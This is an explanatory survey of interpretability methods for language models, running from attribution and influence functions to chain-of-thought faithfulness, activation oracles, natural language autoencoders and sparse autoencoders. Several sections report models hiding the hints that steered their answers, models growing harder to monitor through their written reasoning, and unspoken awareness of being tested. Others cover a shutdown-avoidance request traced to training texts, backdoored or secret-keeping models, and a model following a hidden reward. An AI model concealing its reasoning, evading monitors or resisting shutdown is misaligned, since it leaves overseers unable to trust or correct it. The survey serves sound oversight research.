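Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried AttnLRP on mistakes that models made in ordinary benchmarks, instead of on short prompts written for the purpose. In one benchmark, the prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They asked why a model had chosen a wrong token over a right one, and divided up the difference between the two logits. Miller found that people, too, usually ask why one thing happened rather than another.

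Tan and colleagues could pose the question for only about a fifth of 926 failures. A failure qualified if a replacement token would lead the model to a correct answer and the model clearly preferred the wrong token. Many mistakes don't happen at one identifiable word. Even among the failures that qualified, the credits were informative in only some cases. All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

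Long answers also make it harder to trace a conclusion back to the prompt. Suppose a model reads a table, writes down a subtotal, and uses the subtotal in its conclusion. If a tester deletes the table but leaves the subtotal in place, the conclusion may not change, and the test will miss the table's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a method that records how each generated piece depends on the prompt and on everything the model wrote before it, then adds up the influence along all the paths between the prompt and the conclusion. This improved faithfulness by up to 40 percent on average. The method is likely to matter more for models that write pages of working before they answer.

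| Method | What gets credit | Cost per answer | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences | 32 runs or more | Llama-3-70B |
| AT2 | Tokens or sentences | Under one run, after 64,000 once | Llama-3.1-8B |
| SPEX | Groups of inputs | About 20,000 runs for 100 inputs | GPT-4o mini (size not public) |
| ProxySPEX | Groups of inputs | About a tenth of SPEX | Llama-3.1-8B |
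| AttnLRP | Tokens and internal numbers | About one backward pass | Mixtral 8x7b |

The largest of these models whose size is public has 70 billion parameters. At least for ContextCite, cost shouldn't prevent tests on larger models, since 32 runs of K3 would be affordable for any answer somebody seriously wanted to examine. It is unclear whether the credits would be as accurate on a model of that size. A stronger model might combine more of its inputs, and a simple sum would then fit it less well.

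### Is half a text still a text?

Madsen and colleagues consider an attribution method valid only if training has prepared the model for the changes the method makes to the input. Many methods do not clearly meet this condition. Butler and colleagues give the example of "The sequel truly elevated the original" becoming "The sequel [MASK] [MASK] the original". Some language models are trained on text with blanks like these, but most chatbots are not.

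SPEX and ProxySPEX measure their accuracy on copies of a document with words removed at random. When every word has an even chance of staying, nearly all the copies of a 1,000-word document contain between 450 and 550 of its words. A high score therefore means that the explanation predicts how the model responds when about half the words are missing. It is less clear how well this carries over to the intact document.

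Deleting whole sentences is a reasonable approach for long documents, since a news article with a few sentences missing still reads like a news article. Deleting half of them makes it read less well, but each remaining sentence is intact. A tester can also replace text with a realistic alternative instead of deleting it. Guide Labs' remedy of hiding tokens during training does not help with existing models.

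### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raised a problem that better deletions cannot fix. They considered methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the input features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if its credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of its credits for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people usually count these as advantages.

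Feature attribution methods credit each input with part of a model's output. "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, common methods of this kind, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This applies to questions people often use the credits to answer, such as whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model relies on something irrelevant.

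In the "not good" example, a second model could score "not" at −3 and "good" at +1 and add them. It would give the phrase the same score as the first model, −2, and the same Shapley values, −3 and +1. But deleting "good" would lower the second model's score to −3 and raise the first model's to −1. Someone who has only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether deleting the word will raise or lower the score.

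The theorems show only that the credits carry no guarantee, because a flexible model could behave in either way. Real language models may behave better than the worst case. ContextCite's weighted sums, for instance, predicted the effects of new deletions quite well on several question-answering and summarisation tasks. This evidence covers only the models and tasks tested, so a user with a different task would have to check again.

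Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. Finding out whether a higher income would have changed a decision requires a counterfactual explanation, which takes one run. Shapley values are a poor substitute for this. They are more useful for finding which parts of a prompt to test when there are hundreds and nobody knows which ones to change.

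Reporting interactions would also distinguish the two models, since one has an interaction of −4 and the other has none. But a list of interacting groups is harder to read than a list of words, and a table of 200 interactions would not really explain a decision to an applicant. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading explanation methods on a five-step scale that runs from basic accuracy to predictions confirmed by new experiments. It uses SPEX, which Yu helped invent, as an example of a method that struggles with some of the steps.

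### Tracing an answer to its training data

Sometimes the prompt explains very little of the answer. If a model names the capital of Australia from what it learned in training, deleting sentences from the prompt will not change the answer, so ContextCite will not attribute the answer to them. The explanation must then lie in the training data.

The direct experiment is to retrain the model without a particular text and see whether the answer changes. Butler and colleagues did this with a small image classifier, training it many times on different subsets of a standard collection of pictures. Removing one of several near-duplicates made little difference, while other pictures helped only in combination. For a language model with a trillion parameters, each of these measurements would require another full training run, which no developer will pay for.

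Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. They approximate what would happen if one training example had counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

In this formula, the loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the training example $z$. Its gradient describes how the loss changes as the parameters change. The Hessian $H$ describes how the loss on the whole training set curves, and therefore how strongly the other examples counteract a parameter change in each direction. The output to be explained, such as the logit of "Canberra", is $f$.

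Suppose a model has a single parameter, the gradient of a training example's loss is −4, the curvature is 2, and the gradient of the output is 3. The example's influence is then −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6, so giving it an extra weight of 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.06.

$H$ is a grid with one row and one column for each parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the grid as a collection of much smaller blocks and applied this method to models of that size at Anthropic. They also had to limit the search, because computing a gradient for every training text would take about as much computation as training the model. For some questions, they first used word matching to pick likely texts.

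"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" traced an AI assistant's request not to be shut down to the training texts that most influenced it. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential text shared a few words with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts were about AI systems that wanted to survive. In larger models, training texts in one language also had more influence on answers in another. But a text's influence almost disappeared when its key phrases were in the opposite order from those in the question and answer. For example, a text that named a person before their office had little influence on the answer to a question that named the office first.

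This study remains important, but its estimates rest on several layers of approximation. It covered only the parameters in the feed-forward layers, and it examined models before the later training that turns them into assistants. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC* that the estimates of existing methods often correlate only weakly with what happens when the model is retrained. Their method is far more accurate, but it has to follow the whole course of training, which is difficult when one run takes months.

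Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the full training set of a model with 8 billion parameters, more than 160 billion tokens, for texts that influenced its answers. They compared their method with a standard search technique that ranks texts by shared words. The search technique was better at finding texts that stated the relevant fact, while the influence method was better at finding texts that affected the model's answer. Some of the influential texts did not contain the fact but, for example, made a name more familiar or showed what kind of answer such a question usually has. The two sets of texts became more alike as models grew and trained on more data.

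*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that publishes its models' training data. The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It doesn't measure how much those documents influenced the answer. A prepared index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. The largest model it served at launch had 32 billion parameters, but model size hardly matters because the search never runs the model. The search does require the training text, which companies that publish their models' weights often don't release.

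Such a match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the document as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A search for similar texts, such as the one built into Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, allows looser matches. It can find a passage that makes the same point in different words, but it does not measure how the model would have answered without that passage.

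If a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a travel page with that exact sentence overlaps with the answer verbatim. An article on how Australia chose its seat of government is similar to it in topic. A French encyclopedia entry may have influenced the answer even if they share hardly any words. If 10,000 pages in the training data contain the sentence, OLMoTrace can immediately display some of them, but removing any one from the training data would almost certainly not change the answer, because 9,999 would remain.

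## Can a model's reasons be put into words?

A list of influential sentences or documents leaves the reader to work out how they led to the answer. A language model can write out the connection, either in an explanation after the answer or in reasoning before it. Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first one's activations in ordinary language.

### Asking the model

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to describe the computation behind the answer. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds two numbers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

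Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to reflect how the model reached it than an explanation written afterward. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Every token it writes goes back in as input, so the 13 is available when the model computes the sum. But the model also uses all its layers to compute each token, and something that affects that computation may never appear in the text.

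### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues looked for such influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and reordered the options so that the right answer in every example had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and wrote detailed reasoning to support it even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on one set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues, but the reasoning never mentioned the pattern. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that because the prompts differed only in the biasing feature, that feature must have changed the answer in a way the written reasoning did not show.

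Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in 2025. They asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a claim of unauthorised access to the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In one case, the hint for a trigonometry problem was "the answer is 4", and the model invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

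Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with up to 685 billion parameters, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint, then compared its verdicts with those of a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Young checked the final answers with a separate keyword search.

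| Model | Total parameters | Reasoning acknowledged hint (Claude judge) | Reasoning acknowledged hint (phrases and panel) | Final answer mentioned hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 billion | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
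| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Not public | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, against 39 percent in the original experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters a lot, since Qwen3.5-27B scores either 68.3 or 98.9 percent on the same transcripts depending on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness, at least as these experiments define it, is not an objective property of a model. For hints based on an expert's opinion, some of the judging methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

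The number of active parameters accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation between models, though none of them had a trillion parameters in total. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints that claimed unauthorised access, but only 35.5 percent of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model may therefore get the right answer from a hint but explain it as if it had worked the answer out itself.

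The last column of the table matters most to someone who sees only the final answer. The same keyword search found mentions of the hint in 93 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning: the steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include all the relevant causes. The hint experiments show failures of the third condition. To illustrate a failure of the first, they describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct 13 in the final sum without comment. The written steps would have given a perimeter of 33, so the correct answer must have come from a computation the model didn't write down.

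"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" reviewed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. It recommends that researchers keep written reasoning as a means of communication but test it, for example by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, and warns against relying only on hint experiments. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why models omit hints. The statements in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that. The hint could still nudge the reasoning towards the answer it suggests. This is a fair defence of a chain of thought as a working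 document, but it is less help to a rejected loan applicant, who most needs to know which factor tipped the decision.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a stronger case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). A model can take in a hint like "the answer is A" in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to use. One was an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. It paired the clues with difficult maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

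METR also measured whether each model could work out each clue without writing anything down. In 21,272 runs with clues the model could not work out this way, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This test was more lenient than the one Chen and colleagues used. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model passes by working through the sum, even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even on hard clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

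The result is good news for anyone who wants to monitor a model, even if the assessment was lenient. METR had another model read the problem and the written solution, without the clue, and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the solutions that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. The false alarms could still be a nuisance in practice. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the monitor would raise about 39 alarms per 1,000 runs, and 38 of them would be false.

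The argument works only for tasks that a model cannot do without writing its reasoning down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff ask in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how long those tasks have to be. They point out that if models can reason extensively without writing anything down, developers will find it harder to understand the models' motivations or catch dangerous plans.

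There are signs that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial" and reporting it across most output lengths. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. Anthropic similarly found that its recent model Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

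OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. So the newer model may well behave better, but its reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

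### Can a model report on its own activations?

To explain itself reliably, a model would need some access to its own internal states. Kadavath and colleagues, whom Young cites, found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but a model might make these predictions by recognising which topics are common in its training data.

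A sharper test is to insert a pattern that stands for a known concept into the model's activations, then ask the model about it. The researchers know what a correct report would be because they chose the pattern. Lindsey at Anthropic found that models can sometimes report the content of such patterns, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's interpretability publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an October 2025 paper as evidence that models "can introspect on their internal states".

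If a model can report its reasons accurately only some of the time, its explanations are a weak basis for trust, because a user cannot tell an accurate report from a plausible guess. A model may also be unable to put some of its internal information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

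### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to read activations and answer questions about them in words. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Researchers run the target on some text, record its activations partway through its layers, and insert them into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

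The prompt contains placeholder tokens for the activations. If $h$ is a placeholder's own list of numbers early in the oracle, and $v$ is the list recorded from the target, the new list is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it, so activations from different places are added at a similar strength. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 20)$, the length of $h$ is 5, so $v$ becomes $(0, 5)$ and the result is $(3, 9)$.

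Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracles answered questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should take. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations.

Some tests used target models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty of these models gave hints about a word without using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, involving hidden instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52. An auditor could not rely on a tool that misses four words out of five, but the successes show that it can recover information absent from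 the text. The largest target of known size was Llama-3.3-70B, and training its oracle took only 90 hours on one chip.

For most questions, it is harder to tell where an oracle's answer came from. Suppose someone asks whether the target has noticed that a customer is angry, and the oracle answers yes. It may have found this in the activations, or it may have used them to reconstruct the customer's message and inferred the anger from that. The second answer could be right about the customer without showing whether the target noticed the anger. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

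The question can also prompt a made-up answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10 percent. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one oracle produced an irrelevant, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that doesn't require a question. It uses two networks, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

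Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the guess has an average error of 0.9 and the reconstruction has an average error of 0.3, the score is about 0.67.

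Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat outputs that score well, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To get the summaries, the researchers had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted throughout training.

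A good reconstruction does not prove that the text is true, because the two networks could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether an explanation described something that affected the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that Opus was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They replaced the explanation's references to rabbits with references to mice, and used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two versions into a change in Opus's activations. About half the time, the line then ended with the new rhyme. The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply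 have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and adjusting the activations to match, made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence that the explanation described something Opus was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

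### Unspoken awareness of tests

The best-known result concerns whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the explanations for 26 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. It was under 1 percent for real claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

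The percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the transcript if a grading model found awareness in any of the explanations. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 200 would flag 22 percent of transcripts even if there was no awareness. The low figure for real conversations shows that such errors are much rarer there, but everyday chats are not much like programming problems. Anthropic's own coding sessions are a closer comparison. The grader flagged 2 of 50, both discussions about designing evaluations.

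As expected, the measure also tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and it rose when they strengthened the activations associated with being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to compare tests, and warn that a value of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. It is also unclear how much suspicion some flagged explanations show. One described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, which a model could recognise from its training data without concluding anything about its situation.

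### Mistranslations

The explanations often contain false details. One for the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Readers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was planning in the same way.

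Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were more reliable on broad themes than on details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims did not fall during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Anthropic reads the explanations mainly for themes and tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

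In one trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agents found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they could use explanations of the model's activations, and in under 3 percent with other tools. Explanations of activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

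The method has worked on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, whose size Anthropic does not publish. It takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 500-token answer takes about 250,000 tokens. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the verbalizer would have another 2.8 trillion, and a reconstructor built from the first two-thirds of the layers would have nearly 1.9 trillion. Researchers also cannot tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence, or whether the verbalizer added an inference of its own.

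## How are concepts found inside a trillion-parameter model?

Instead of having a verbalizer describe an activation in prose, researchers can test the activation for one concept at a time.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in another model's activations. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot registers that a customer is angry. Researchers collect a thousand angry messages and a thousand calm ones, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at one layer. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two groups:

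$$p(\text{angry}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and $\sigma$ is the curve from 0 to 1. With $h = (2, -1, 3)$, $w = (0.5, 1, 1)$ and $b = -2$, $w \cdot h + b$ is 1, so the probe's estimated probability of anger is 73 percent.

If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain information about anger that a simple weighted sum can extract. This shows that the information is decodable, as Madsen and colleagues put it, but the model may not use it to produce the reply. The activations also contain many other details about the message, such as its spelling, and much of this may have no effect on the reply. To find out whether the information about anger affects the reply, researchers have to change the activations along $w$ and see whether the reply changes.

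To train a probe, someone also has to think of the concept first and collect examples of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how this went wrong with a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers assumed that the model would represent each square as holding a black or a white piece, but it represented the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe for the wrong concept can fail even when the model has a good representation of the board.

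### Superposition

Templeton and colleagues inspected a random sample of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. This makes it hard to find concepts that nobody has thought of by examining individual neurons, even though each has only one activation per token. The usual explanation for the unrelated contexts is superposition, the theory that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions.

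Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features stored in two neurons, one each. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back fully separates the features again. In superposition, the directions overlap, which is unavoidable once there are more features than dimensions.

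Five features can share two neurons if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the measurements along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Ignoring values below 0.5 leaves only feature 1, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2. The measurement is 0.62 along feature 2 and only 0.19 along features 1 and 3, so the same cutoff picks out the wrong feature. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once.

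Larger models have room for many more directions. Kimi K3's lists have 7,168 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by only about 0.012, on a scale where identical directions score 1. A model could therefore fit far more than 7,168 directions before they interfered badly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some researchers still dispute that neurons need to be decomposed in this way. If the theory is right, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance which concepts they represent.

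### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active internal features. Its encoder works out how strongly each feature is present in an activation list $x$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off completely. The decoder then tries to rebuild the list by adding up one direction, $d_i$, for each active feature:

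$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the numbers in both halves to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Neither part requires labels. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

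Suppose the list is $(3, 4)$ and the autoencoder has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It can rebuild the list exactly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are 7 and 5, so training favours the single feature. Researchers want this because a concept that the model stores as one direction should come out as one feature.

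The penalty also leads the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of every feature it uses, because doing so lowers the total loss. With the third feature at 5, the loss is 5, but at 4.5 it is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this problem at OpenAI by dropping the penalty. Their version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error.

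### Labelling and steering

The autoencoder produces numbered features, and researchers have to work out what each one represents. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active and usually have a language model describe what the passages have in common. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, feature 31,164,353 was strongly active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

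Templeton and colleagues checked feature labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" by having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand passages per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly nearly always matched its label. Those that activated it weakly matched less well, and for the bridge feature they included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to measure how often a feature failed to activate when it should have.

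A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high on an earlier automated test because it covered all the cases where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where it wasn't.

Steering tests whether the label describes what the feature does to the output. Researchers fix the feature at a chosen strength $c$ while the model is running, which in effect changes the activations to

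$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ now has length 1. Setting the third feature in the example above from 0 to 5 would add $(3, 4)$ to the list.

Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural strength. The tests on computer code are more informative. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on other bugs, but not on the same spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Another feature seemed to represent functions that add. Turning it up made Claude report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

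The model never saw activations five or ten times their natural maximum in training, so steering at that strength has the validity problem that Madsen and colleagues raised for deleted words. Switching a feature off is a gentler test. Templeton and colleagues switched features off for the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which Claude should complete with "sad" and not "happy". The features that mattered most represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Some of the most active features, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", mattered much less, so, as with probes, finding a feature in the model did not show that the model relied on it.

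Features have two advantages over probes. An autoencoder is trained once and yields millions of features, and some of them represent concepts nobody would have thought to look for. When Claude was asked to forget a word and falsely replied that it had, the researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active, and strengthening it made Claude reply that it could not forget. The researchers also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find their features, but these probes were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. Probes built from thousands of examples might have done better.

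### The scale-up from one layer

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Many people doubted that the method would work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of undisclosed size. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the list of numbers that passes between layers halfway through the model.

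On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. But 65 percent of the 34 million features were dead, meaning they were never active over 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

The size of the dictionary, the full set of features, also affects what the features stand for. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

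A month later, Gao and colleagues described a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features, which they trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7 percent of its features were dead, thanks to changes in the training method.

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire studied DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two autoencoders, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, with features for behaviour such as backtracking. Steering R1 had no effect at the very start of its reasoning and worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire guesses that this opening appeared so often in R1's training that the model processed it as part of the prompt.

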